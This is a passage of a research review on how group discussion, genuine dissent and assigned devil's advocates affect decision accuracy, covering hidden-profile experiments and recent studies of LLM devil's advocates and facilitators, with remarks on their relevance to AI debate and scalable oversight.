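Groups don't always accept the right answer when a member has it, even on puzzles where it can be proved. In DeliData, when exactly one member began with the right answer, that member convinced at least one other person only 35% of the time. The online groups had a few minutes and didn't have to agree, and some members may not have cared much. Psychology volunteers in the pilot study did better than the crowd workers, rising from 19% correct to 57%, so motivation probably explains part of the gap.

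Listeners may also lack the concepts that the proof requires. Trouche and colleagues discuss an older experiment in which 13-year-olds debated a physics problem that depended on the difference between how fast a point on a turning object moves and how fast the object turns. Discussion made their answers worse, because the children who were wrong had sensible arguments and nobody could follow the better argument. This is worrying for scalable oversight, since a weak judge who lacks the concepts behind a strong AI's answer is in much the same position.

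Massolo and colleagues found that groups can reason badly even when their members aren't missing any concepts. They asked Argentinian students whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed logically. Students in groups of three to five got 6.07 right on average, against 5.70 for those working alone. But on the two invalid arguments with believable conclusions, the groups did worse, with 0.99 right against 1.22. One of these arguments was that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true but does not follow, since the premises would still hold if every writer were a famous woman who did not act. In a second experiment, where the same students worked alone and then in groups, discussion again did not improve their answers on invalid arguments.

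A likely reason is that everyone in the group already believed the conclusion, so nobody looked for flaws in the argument. Two copies of one AI model could fail in the same way because they share blind spots.

### Questions that nobody in the room can prove

Laughlin placed group tasks on a scale from intellective tasks, which have an answer that can be shown to be correct, to judgments, such as matters of taste, which have no agreed right answer. Numerical estimates come in between. The Eiffel Tower, for example, has an exact height, but few people could prove it to the rest of their group.

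Keeping people apart when they estimate can help, because averaging cancels many of their errors if those errors point in different directions, and conversation may make everyone err in the same direction. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested this on an audience of 5,180 people. Everyone first answered eight questions alone. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered alone again.

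Navajas and colleagues found that the average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first guesses. A second try without discussion improved the averages by less than 3%, so extra thinking time was not the cause. But one or two group answers were no better than the average of five or ten people's first guesses. The advantage appeared only when the answers of several groups were combined. Discussion made the answers within each group more alike, but it also made the groups differ more from each other, and those differences partly cancelled out in the average. Applying this result would mean keeping the groups separate and averaging their answers at the end.

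Navajas and colleagues did not record what the groups said in that minute. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated the experiment in text chats and found two main ways of reaching agreement. Suppose four people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres tall. They could drop the extremes and average the rest, which gives 350 metres. Or they could set aside their guesses and reason that the tower is about as tall as a 100-floor building with 3.5 metres per floor, which also gives 350 metres.

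Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues then told 30 groups to pool their numbers and another 30 to break the problem into parts. The second set had slightly lower error (by 0.26 standard deviations). In a further experiment, people who worked alone also improved when they broke the problem into parts, but less than people who did so in groups. Breaking a problem into parts gives other group members something to check, such as the height of a floor, which a bare guess of 500 metres does not. Debate relies on the same idea when the debaters narrow their dispute to a claim the judge can test.

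Discussion can improve answers in crowds, although a popular mistake could spread further there than in a small group. At science fairs in 11 French towns, Mercier and Claidière (2021, *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*) seated groups of roughly 20 to 210 people in a grid. Everyone thought in silence for five minutes and then talked with their neighbours. Correct answers rose from 12% to 84% on a version of the puzzle about Paul and Linda, and from 41% to 91% on a puzzle about the price of a sweet and a baguette. Before discussion, a majority was right in two of the 13 groups that worked on these puzzles, compared with all 13 afterwards.

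*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, reports an earlier experiment with large groups. The right answer to a reasoning puzzle spread when people could argue, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

Mercier and Claidière's results on estimates were less clear. When people guessed the number of lifts in the Empire State Building, discussion improved both individual guesses and group averages. When they guessed the number of goals in the 2010 football World Cup, the typical individual error fell from 96 goals to 52, but the group averages did not improve. Individual guesses can get better without the average getting better. Suppose the true number is 150, and two people guess 100 and 200. Each is off by 50, but their average is exactly right. If they then talk and both settle on 140, each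 is off by only 10, but so is their average. Discussion improves the average only when it moves the whole group towards the truth, as it did with the lifts, which nearly everybody had underestimated.

The value of discussion depends on who uses the result. It helps the participants even when they can't prove any answer correct, but an outsider who already has all their separate guesses may gain much less from listening.

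### Lazy with one's own reasons, demanding with others'

Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning offers an explanation for why people who reason badly alone reason well together. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they propose that the function of human reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments. On this view, someone making a case can offer the first reason that comes to mind, because a listener will object if it is poor. The listener has to be more careful, since a bad argument may lead to a false belief. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber describe people's production of reasons as "biased and lazy" and their evaluation of other people's reasons as "much more objective and demanding".

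Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested whether people judge their own arguments more critically when they think someone else made them. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments. They then judged arguments about the same problems that were presented as other people's, though one was their own. Of those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when it supported an invalid answer, so they weren't rejecting arguments indiscriminately.

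But about half of the participants did notice. According to Discover's article on the study, the experimenters excluded these people, who tended to do well on the logic problems, from the final analysis. The rest may have paid little attention to the problems or to their own answers. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about careful reasoners, whom an oversight team would presumably want as judges.

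In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, the psychologist Jonathan Evans (2011) objects that the theory takes too narrow a view of reasoning. He grants that people often construct arguments for answers they reached by intuition, and that reasoning may have evolved for argument. But he holds that people came to use it for reflective thinking and for decisions with real consequences. His objection fits the finding that people improved their estimates by working through them alone, although the further gain in groups fits the theory. For oversight, whether people evaluate arguments better than they produce them matters more than what reasoning evolved for. If they do, someone who could not write a good argument may still be able to judge one.

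People might also accept or reject a reason because of who gives it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) reply that trust affects how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but that with the same effort, it should not change their verdict. They cite a preliminary experiment in which people rated equally strong arguments about the same whether or not the source was trustworthy. This could still be a problem in AI debate, where a judge who distrusts one debater may not put in the effort to follow its longest and best argument.

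The theory also predicts that the more opinions conflict, the more time people spend evaluating arguments rather than producing them, and the better the outcome (Mercier, 2016). The DeliData discussions give this some support. In *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) counted how many different answers each group started with. Groups with more variety gained more from discussion, whether or not one of their answers was right. Larger groups also gained more, but size added nothing once Karadzhov and colleagues accounted for variety. They didn't assign the starting answers, so some other difference between the groups may explain the gain. A difference of opinion also doesn't help if nobody mentions it, which is one reason psychologists study dissenters separately.

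### When the goal is to win

People can disagree without wanting to win. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion seems to help when people share incentives but disagree. In most of the experiments above, participants had no reason to want anyone else to be wrong. To test whether wanting to win does harm, an experimenter has to vary whether participants are trying to win.

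*Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007) compared the accuracy of people who discussed Wason's task face to face with that of people who took part in competitive auctions, where money could put their interests in conflict. The auction participants learned to solve the task as well as members of cooperative groups did, and both kinds of participant applied what they had learned to new problems. Competition itself therefore need not stop people from finding the right answer.

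An auction is a poor model of a debate. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute the learning to pooled information and feedback about payoffs. The experimenters could give that feedback because they knew the answer. AI debaters get no such feedback, because the judge who rewards them doesn't know the answer. Bidders also don't need to persuade anyone, so we can't learn from the auctions whether wanting to win makes people's arguments less honest.

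## Does a real dissenter help more than an assigned devil's advocate?

When everyone in a group agrees, nobody has much reason to look for mistakes. The group can invite someone who really disagrees, or assign one of its members to object. The Catholic Church has tried both, as the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*. In 1587 it created the office of devil's advocate, whose holder argued against each candidate for sainthood. It abolished the traditional office in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa, it asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, one of her fiercest critics, to make the case against her.

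Assigning someone to object is much easier than finding someone who disagrees. A committee chair can do it in a sentence, and the designer of an AI system can do it by adding "find fault with this answer" to a prompt. The assigned objector may make the same arguments as a real dissenter. Nemeth wanted to know whether people would respond to those arguments in the same way when the objector had been assigned.

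### The same arguments from a believer and a role-player

Nemeth and colleagues published two experiments on this in 2001. In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for the victim's pain and suffering, choosing among eight ranges that went up to "over $525,000". Earlier tests had shown that people would favour a low figure, and everyone chose one below $150,000.

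The participants didn't know that the experimenters had written all the other members' messages in advance. Two of these supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant. In one version of the experiment, the third agreed too. In another, the third argued for high compensation and appeared to believe in it. In the last, the third made exactly the same arguments, but only because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

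Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers noted whether each thought was original or a paraphrase and which side it favoured. People who had faced the believer listed the most original thoughts and considered both sides. People who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own first opinion than those who had faced the believer.

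Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate seems to have the opposite of the intended effect, because people end up convincing themselves that they were right all along. But Nemeth compares the devil's advocate with a dissenter who believes the opposing view, so a devil's advocate could do worse than that and still do better than no dissenter at all.

The participants might also have assumed that the devil's advocate secretly agreed with them. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by comparing a genuine dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the first kind disagreed with the argument they were assigned, knew that the second agreed with it, and did not know the third's real opinion. They discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then listed as many solutions as they could. The genuine dissenter led participants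 to produce more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did, and the three kinds of devil's advocate did not detectably differ in their effect.

The devil's advocate who agreed with the argument is the most informative of the three. This person had the same belief as the genuine dissenter and used the same words, and everyone knew it. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked this person to object. In Spirituality & Health, Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part because they have no hope of changing that person's mind.

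Since the words were identical, the difference must have come from what the listeners believed about the speaker. It should therefore disappear when a judge reads an AI's argument without knowing whether somebody assigned its position. But real dissenters usually disagree for a reason, so they may know of a flaw that a role-player would have to search for. The scripts removed this advantage, so these experiments can't measure how much it helps.

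These studies also can't show whether dissent leads to right answers. There is no correct payment for pain and suffering, and a longer list of solutions doesn't show that the group would choose a good one. Thinking about both sides probably helps people who started out wrong, but it could also make people who started out right doubt their answer.

### Which evidence groups look for

A group that favours one option often looks mainly for information that supports it. For example, a committee that likes one supplier may ask for references only from that supplier's satisfied customers. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested whether dissent reduces this bias. Their participants were 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, while in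 others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate, so the experiment could compare real and assigned dissent.

Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for evidence. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, probably because people who are less sure of their choice have more reason to look for evidence against it.

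In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) used a similar design to study people's tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. The tendency fell in groups that had both a real difference of opinion and a devil's advocate. Assigned dissent may therefore work better when it is added to real dissent than when it replaces it. But putting in less money is not always the right decision, and the researchers discussed whether the groups had behaved rationally.

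### A best answer that no member can see

Psychologists measure accuracy with a hidden profile, a group task whose best answer appears only when members pool facts that each holds alone. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three to choose a long-distance pilot for an airline from four candidates, each with ten attributes. One good attribute was being able to concentrate for long periods, and one bad attribute was a reputation as a know-it-all.

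Candidate A had four good attributes and six bad ones. Every member learned all four good ones, but the experimenters divided the six bad ones among the members, two to each. They did the same for B and D. They did roughly the opposite for candidate C, who was the best. Every member learned all three of C's bad attributes and one good one, plus two of the other six good ones.

| Candidate | What each member knew | What the three knew together |
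|---|---|---|
| A, B or D | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |
| C | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

Candidate C looked like the worst of the four to each member. Without discussion, the group would almost certainly have voted for the wrong candidate, even though its members together had all the information they needed to choose C. In preliminary tests, 62 of 71 students who saw all the attributes chose C, compared with 9 of 83 who saw one member's share.

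Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of task in 1985. In their experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the experimenters divided it among the members. Disagreement did not help, although Stasser and Titus had expected it to make members exchange facts. Groups given conflicting information chose the best option 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose members all had information pointing to the same wrong option. But people don't always form the opinion that their information suggests, and at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended pattern of opinions.

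In 2002, Brodbeck and colleagues found that half of the groups whose members all favoured different options succeeded, while none of the groups in agreement did. But each group had three members choosing among three options, so when they all disagreed, one of them was always right. The success could have come from that member rather than from the disagreement. Adding a fourth candidate in the 2006 experiment solved this problem, because all three members could then disagree and all be wrong.

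### When dissenters are right, and when everyone is wrong

The students in the 2006 experiment studied their information, wrote down which candidate they preferred, and then handed everything back. The experimenters then put them into groups according to their preferences. They told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that members had some information in common and some that was unique. Each group had to reach a unanimous decision. The results cover 135 groups:

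| Group before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody favoured C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one member favoured C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, raising the success rate from 7% to 26%, although this difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The effect of having someone who favoured C was much clearer. The success rate was nearly the same whether two members agreed against a third (43.5%) or all three had different favourites (43%).

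The members who favoured C had no more information than anyone else, so they could not have proved that they were right. The students who solved the puzzle about Paul and Linda could win over a group with a short proof, but in this case the group had to assemble the proof from facts that different members held.

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. The groups that disagreed also mentioned more of the available information, 71% compared with 54%, and repeated each item about twice as often. In one group that agreed, members told each other which candidate they preferred, found that they had the same favourite, and stopped without mentioning any of the information.

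Groups that disagreed also had less biased discussions. Members of groups that agreed tended more to repeat facts everyone already knew and facts that supported their own choice. On a scale where 0.5 means no bias, the bias towards facts everyone knew was 0.64 in groups that agreed and 0.54 in groups that disagreed. The bias towards facts that supported the speaker's choice was 0.65 and 0.54, respectively.

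To find out which change mattered, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues first looked at how much each group talked about C, which explained nearly all the benefit of disagreement. They then asked why groups that disagreed talked more about C even when nobody favoured C. The amount of discussion about the other three candidates explained the whole difference. Bias explained only part of it, and added nothing once they controlled for the amount of discussion.

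For example, one member may defend A while another defends B. Each has a reason to mention the other candidate's bad attributes, and once neither candidate looks good, the group has a reason to reconsider C. A group that agrees on A from the beginning may never reconsider C.

More discussion is probably not enough to improve decisions, though. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite several other experiments in which groups discussed more but did not decide better, and they think the discussion must also be less biased. Their analysis is also correlational, since the experimenters did not control how long each group talked. Assignment to groups was not fully random either, because it depended on how many people favoured C.

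### Partisan speakers and fair listeners

Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, used a modified version of the pilot task with 30 groups of three people who already knew each other. Half of the groups began with information that gave every member the same wrong favourite, and half with information that gave each member a different wrong favourite. As training, some groups of each kind first did a jigsaw puzzle and heard an explanation of why they should either value unique facts or not hold on to their first choice.

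Overall, 57% of the groups chose the best candidate, and neither disagreement nor training had a reliable effect on the decision. Disagreement seemed to help the ten groups without training, but the evidence did not meet the usual standard. With only five groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Klocke also found that when members disagreed, they mentioned more facts in favour of their own candidate but evaluated the information more fairly. Groups made better decisions when their members evaluated information fairly, but the one-sidedness of the conversation was not clearly connected with the quality of the decision.

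Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that disagreement made discussion less one-sided. Klocke attributes this to weaker opinions among their participants, who disagreed because they weighed similar information differently. Klocke instead gave each member information that clearly favoured one candidate. People with stronger opinions may try harder to persuade the others. But if every candidate has a supporter, the group still hears good and bad things about each candidate, even though each speaker is one-sided. AI debate relies on much the same idea, except that its judge does not take part in the argument.

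### Assigning an advocate to every option

If one-sided speakers can give a group a fair picture, assigning a speaker to each option might do the same. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, tested this with 28 groups of three students. Each group made four decisions, including which flat to rent and which applicant to hire. The first three were hidden profiles with three options each.

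Half of the groups discussed freely. In the other half, each member spent three minutes arguing for one option, whatever they thought of it. The members then swapped roles twice, so that everybody argued for every option, and finished with a few minutes of free discussion. Swapping roles prevented anyone from identifying too closely with one side. It also allowed members to mention every fact they knew, since someone who only defended B would have no reason to mention a fact against it.

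The assigned advocates brought out more information. Their groups mentioned 44% of the unique facts, compared with 38% in free discussion, and the share rose with practice, from 37% in the first task to 49% in the fourth. But these groups did not make significantly better decisions. Only 7% of all the hidden-profile discussions ended with the right choice, and no group found the right answer unless at least one member had favoured it at the start. When most or all members began with the same favourite, the group chose it 91% of the time.

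So groups can fail even when all the facts are shared. Greitemeyer and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment without a real discussion. People received one member's share of the information, formed an opinion, and then read the record of an imaginary discussion that contained all the facts. Most kept their wrong opinion because they thought the facts supporting it were more credible and more important. People who had received no information beforehand mostly chose correctly from the same record. An AI or human judge may have the same difficulty if it forms an opinion about an answer before reading the objections.

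These results make assigned advocacy look much worse than real dissent, but the two 2006 experiments are hard to compare. In 64 of the 84 hidden-profile discussions in the advocacy experiment, all three members initially favoured the same wrong option. The pilot task was easier in one respect, because its three wrong candidates looked equally good. The advocacy experiment was also small, so it had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement in decisions.

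Groups that pool more unique information usually make better decisions. Nicholson et al. summarise a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, which found a strong correlation (0.56) between the two. The correlation may be partly due to groups that are willing to change their minds also being more willing to share facts.

### A devil's advocate who helped

*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on a hidden profile than groups in free discussion. The task was a murder mystery by Stasser in which members had to combine their clues to identify the culprit.

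The role differed from the one in the advocacy experiment. *Devil's Advocates* (Roberto, 2012) explains that the team asked one member of each group to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently. The devil's advocate did not have to defend a particular suspect, and could presumably change direction when a new clue came up. Roberto adds that the team did not observe what the devil's advocates did. In other research, however, Roberto has found that devil's advocates are more effective when they encourage people to explore new options than when they only attack existing ones.

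Along with the improvement, groups with a devil's advocate had more emotional conflict. Waddell and colleagues warn that this conflict may make the chosen solution harder to carry out. They also think the benefit may be smaller when the information points more strongly to the wrong answer, as it did in the advocacy experiment.

### Structured opposition in management

Management researchers have studied assigned opposition since 1969, usually by asking groups to recommend a strategy for a company. They compare devil's advocacy, in which someone criticises a plan, with dialectical inquiry, in which someone also proposes an opposing plan. They usually compare both techniques with groups that seek consensus and with decision makers who receive only an expert's recommendation.

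Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry have generally done better than these alternatives. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) cites a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan among the evidence that both techniques can improve decisions. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Charles Schwenk's 1990 summary of the research found that people who had heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who had not. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, reports that both techniques had also improved group performance compared with unopposed expert advice.

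Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied middle managers who were advancing quickly in their careers. The managers made better decisions with structured opposition than by seeking consensus, but they were less willing to accept those decisions. Practice made the techniques more effective.

Researchers have not settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Fjermestad reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments, mostly with students, favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies of working managers support dialectical inquiry. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments that went against this pattern. Business students and experienced managers played a business simulation, and dialectical inquiry led to better long-term planning than devil's advocacy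 or consensus. Participants were also more satisfied with it.

Most of this evidence is about the quality of plans rather than the accuracy of answers. A company's strategy can't be checked against a known correct answer, and criticism can make a plan look more thorough without making it more likely to succeed.

### Why the results differ

The findings contradict each other partly because the studies compared devil's advocates with different things. Nemeth compared them mainly with genuine dissenters, while management researchers compared them with consensus or expert advice. A devil's advocate can be less useful than a genuine dissenter and still be more useful than no opposition. None of the experiments above tested whether groups answer questions with known answers more accurately with a genuine dissenter than with a devil's advocate, so we don't know how large the difference in accuracy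 is.

The information people begin with probably matters too. Group members in the management experiments typically received the same information. Greitemeyer and colleagues point out that opposition could help them simply by making each person think harder about facts they already had. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, provide some support for this. Groups that used structured opposition made better recommendations than their members had made individually, on average, but groups that sought consensus did not.

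In a hidden profile, people also have to accept facts from others that contradict their own opinion. Greitemeyer and colleagues worry that assigned opposition "might only help groups in situations where one does not need groups".

AI oversight could involve either situation. If two AIs read the same database program, they have the same facts, and arguing may help by making each look harder for a bug. If one AI has tested the program and the other has read the customers' complaints, they have to combine what they know. The management studies are more relevant to the first case, and the hidden-profile studies to the second.

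The roles people were given may explain some of the remaining differences. The members who helped to solve the murder mystery were assigned a job but no conclusion, so they resemble an AI critic that chooses its side more than a debater who must defend an answer. In the advocacy experiment, people had to support each option in turn, so the other members could learn little about the speaker's own view.

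Role-play may also work better when people take it more seriously. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes investors who choose a stock, then spend several days writing a detailed case against buying it and have to answer questions about that case. Nemeth thinks this is close to real dissent because the investors seriously consider that they may be wrong. This is plausible, but an example from one firm can't show that the practice leads to better investments.

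Psychologists still hold different views of devil's advocacy. In *Better Than Individuals?*, O'Connor and Nemeth (2019) maintain that dissent should be authentic and that role-play is less effective. In *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026) start from the premise that devil's advocacy improves group decisions, and develop a questionnaire to measure people's tendency to take on the role.

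### Whether a mistaken dissenter helps

Nemeth argues that dissenters make people think more broadly even when the dissenters are wrong. The pilot experiment supports a similar claim about accuracy, since 12 of the 46 groups whose members disagreed and were all wrong still found the best candidate. But every group in those conditions began with a majority for a wrong answer or with no majority, so almost anything that made members reconsider could have helped them.

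A mistaken dissenter might do harm when the group is already right. Greitemeyer and colleagues checked for a similar problem with assigned advocates in their fourth task, where each member's information favoured the best option. Of the 28 groups, 25 chose it, and the advocates did not make decisions significantly worse. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest harm, and it did not test people who sincerely believed in a wrong answer.

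Whether mistaken dissent is worth having therefore depends on how often the first answer is wrong. Suppose an AI writes 100 programs, of which 80 work, and a group of reviewers at first thinks the 20 faulty ones work too. If mistaken dissent raised the reviewers' success rate on those 20 from 7% to 26%, as it did in the pilot task, they would correct about four more mistakes. But if it also persuaded them to reject one in ten of the working programs, they would make eight new mistakes.

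## Can an AI devil's advocate improve a human group's decision?

Colleagues can resent a person who plays devil's advocate for constantly objecting, and that person may worry about whether the group still accepts them. An AI has no standing in the group to lose. But as with a person assigned the role, everyone knows it was told to object. In Nemeth's experiments, assigned dissent did less to open people's minds than the same words from someone who actually disagreed.

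An AI should do better than a person if the main problem with devil's advocates is the social penalty for objecting, but no better if listeners discount any objection they know to be assigned. The clearest test would give groups the same objections from an AI, a human role-player and a genuine dissenter. The experiments below mostly compare groups with and without an AI challenger, so they are better evidence on whether such a challenger helps at all than on whether it does better than a person.

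### Challenging the group or its AI adviser

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked groups of two or three people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The cases came from a dataset of real defendants, so the researchers knew who had reoffended. Each member read a defendant's profile and made a prediction alone, then saw the prediction of a statistical model called RiskComp. The group discussed the case in a text chat, everyone predicted again, and the majority's prediction became the group's decision.

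The researchers deliberately gave RiskComp a weakness by leaving Black defendants with fewer than ten prior offences out of its training data. Among the cases that groups could receive, it was correct for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others.

A language model, GPT-3.5, played devil's advocate in four ways. It challenged either the majority's first prediction or RiskComp's prediction. It either posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing more, or followed the chat and replied when someone argued for the prediction it opposed. It objected whether or not that prediction was right. The experimenters told the participants about its role, and the chat marked its messages with a red skull.

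Of the 120 groups, 24 had no devil's advocate. Compared with these, only the interactive version that challenged RiskComp significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047), which is probably no more than about seven percentage points. The evidence is also weak, because the result would not be significant after the usual correction for testing four designs.

The source of the gain is unclear. A group can improve by following the AI more often when it is right or less often when it is wrong, and neither changed significantly on its own. Most of the improvement was for defendants like those in RiskComp's training data. The benefit was unreliable for defendants missing from that data, where a challenge would have been most useful. Chiang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the challenger was given RiskComp's prediction but no information about its training,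 so it could not identify which predictions were most doubtful.

Challenging RiskComp seemed to work better than challenging the majority, though this difference was not quite significant either (p = 0.064). GPT-3.5 may not have argued well enough to change the majority's mind, or people may have talked less freely when it challenged their opinions. People also find it easier to abandon an AI's prediction than to admit their own mistake.

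The chat logs contain both useful and useless objections. In one group, the challenger pointed out that a defendant was 21, not a juvenile. In others, it repeated itself or asked about facts that nobody had, and one participant suggested letting "the devil dance by its own". Current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5 and would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### A facilitator that objects when agreement comes quickly

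An AI can object only some of the time. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that could play devil's advocate when a group seemed to agree too fast, but could also help in other ways.

The task was a hidden profile. Groups of three chose among three candidates for a university post, each rated on ten attributes such as teaching and funding. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All members knew four attributes, and each also knew two that the others did not. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings and the other two had three each, but each member's own information favoured a different candidate.

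The researchers randomly divided 138 groups into three sets of 46. One set had no facilitator. GPT-5 facilitated the other two, writing privately to each member in one and to the whole group in the other. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or play devil's advocate by arguing for a candidate other than the group's favourite. After new messages arrived, it scored how helpful each of these actions would be, and it intervened only if the highest score was above 70 out of 100. The researchers did not give it the right answer, and its only information about the candidates' ratings came from what members wrote in the chat.

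| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that unanimously chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Participants who received a summary | None | 98% | 100% |
| Participants who saw encouragement to contribute | None | 22% | 59% |
| Participants who saw a devil's-advocate message | None | 56% | 76% |

The improvement is large, and both forms of facilitation differed significantly from no facilitation (p = 0.022 for each). But we don't know how much of it came from the devil's advocate, because Córdova and colleagues did not test the three kinds of message separately. Comparing groups that received an objection with those that did not would be misleading, since the model objected mainly when members agreed quickly. The share of people who received a devil's advocate message was 20 percentage points higher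 when the model wrote to the whole group than when it wrote privately, but accuracy was the same. This weakly suggests that the devil's advocate was not the main cause of the improvement, although the two conditions also differed in other ways.

The measure of success also combines accuracy with agreement. A group succeeded, and its members received a bonus, only if all three chose A, so a two-to-one vote for A counted as a failure. With a facilitator, the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate were more than four times as high, and members wrote about 60% more messages expressing agreement. The facilitator may therefore have helped partly by getting members who knew the answer to persuade the others, which is nearly the opposite of what a devil's advocate is meant to do.

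There is some evidence for this. In 15 of the groups without a facilitator, all three members had seen enough facts by the end to identify A as the best candidate, but only nine of those groups chose A unanimously. Of the 31 such groups with a facilitator, 23 did. The facilitator also seems to have brought out more information when it wrote to the whole group. Those groups mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about A, compared with 1.7 in groups without help. Groups whose facilitator sent private messages mentioned 1.9, which was not a significant increase.

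Facilitation doesn't always have this effect. Córdova and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a language model facilitator led groups to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions. Their own task was also easier than many hidden profiles, because one member's information already favoured the right candidate. They did not test groups whose members all start out favouring the same wrong candidate, where a devil's advocate should matter most.

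### Speaking for a member who is afraid to dissent

Sometimes a group already has a dissenter who prefers to keep quiet. An AI could make it easier for that person to speak by raising its own objections or by passing on the dissenter's. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in 24 groups of Korean participants.

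Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", who discussed which employee to promote and which contractor to hire. The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus, although everyone got the same payment in the end. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a riskier one, so the junior usually disagreed with three people who seemed to control part of the junior's pay.

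Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, the AI posted a gentle counterargument after every eight messages. In the other 12, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. The seniors did not know about this private channel. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, had proposed such a system in the hope that it would make juniors feel safer. The juniors rated their experience from 1 to 7:

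| Juniors' average | No AI | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The AI's counterarguments made juniors feel more satisfied and less marginalised, but did not make them feel safer. One junior said that because the AI also disagreed, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out". The private channel made juniors feel less safe and less influential. They may have typed more with it, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they did not send more messages.

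The private channel experiment comes closest to separating the social risk of dissent from the effect of listeners knowing that the dissent was assigned. The channel protected juniors from the risk of dissenting openly, and it conveyed their real opinions, but the seniors thought the messages came from an AI. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors then watched the group ignore their arguments. Removing the social risk therefore did little good when listeners discounted the source.

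This is only suggestive, because Lee and colleagues did not show other groups the same messages under a person's name. Several participants said, though, that they might have paid more attention if the messages had seemed to come from a human. Practical problems with the private channel could also explain some of the juniors' dissatisfaction. The juniors had to manage two conversations at once and wait for the AI's next turn before their point appeared.

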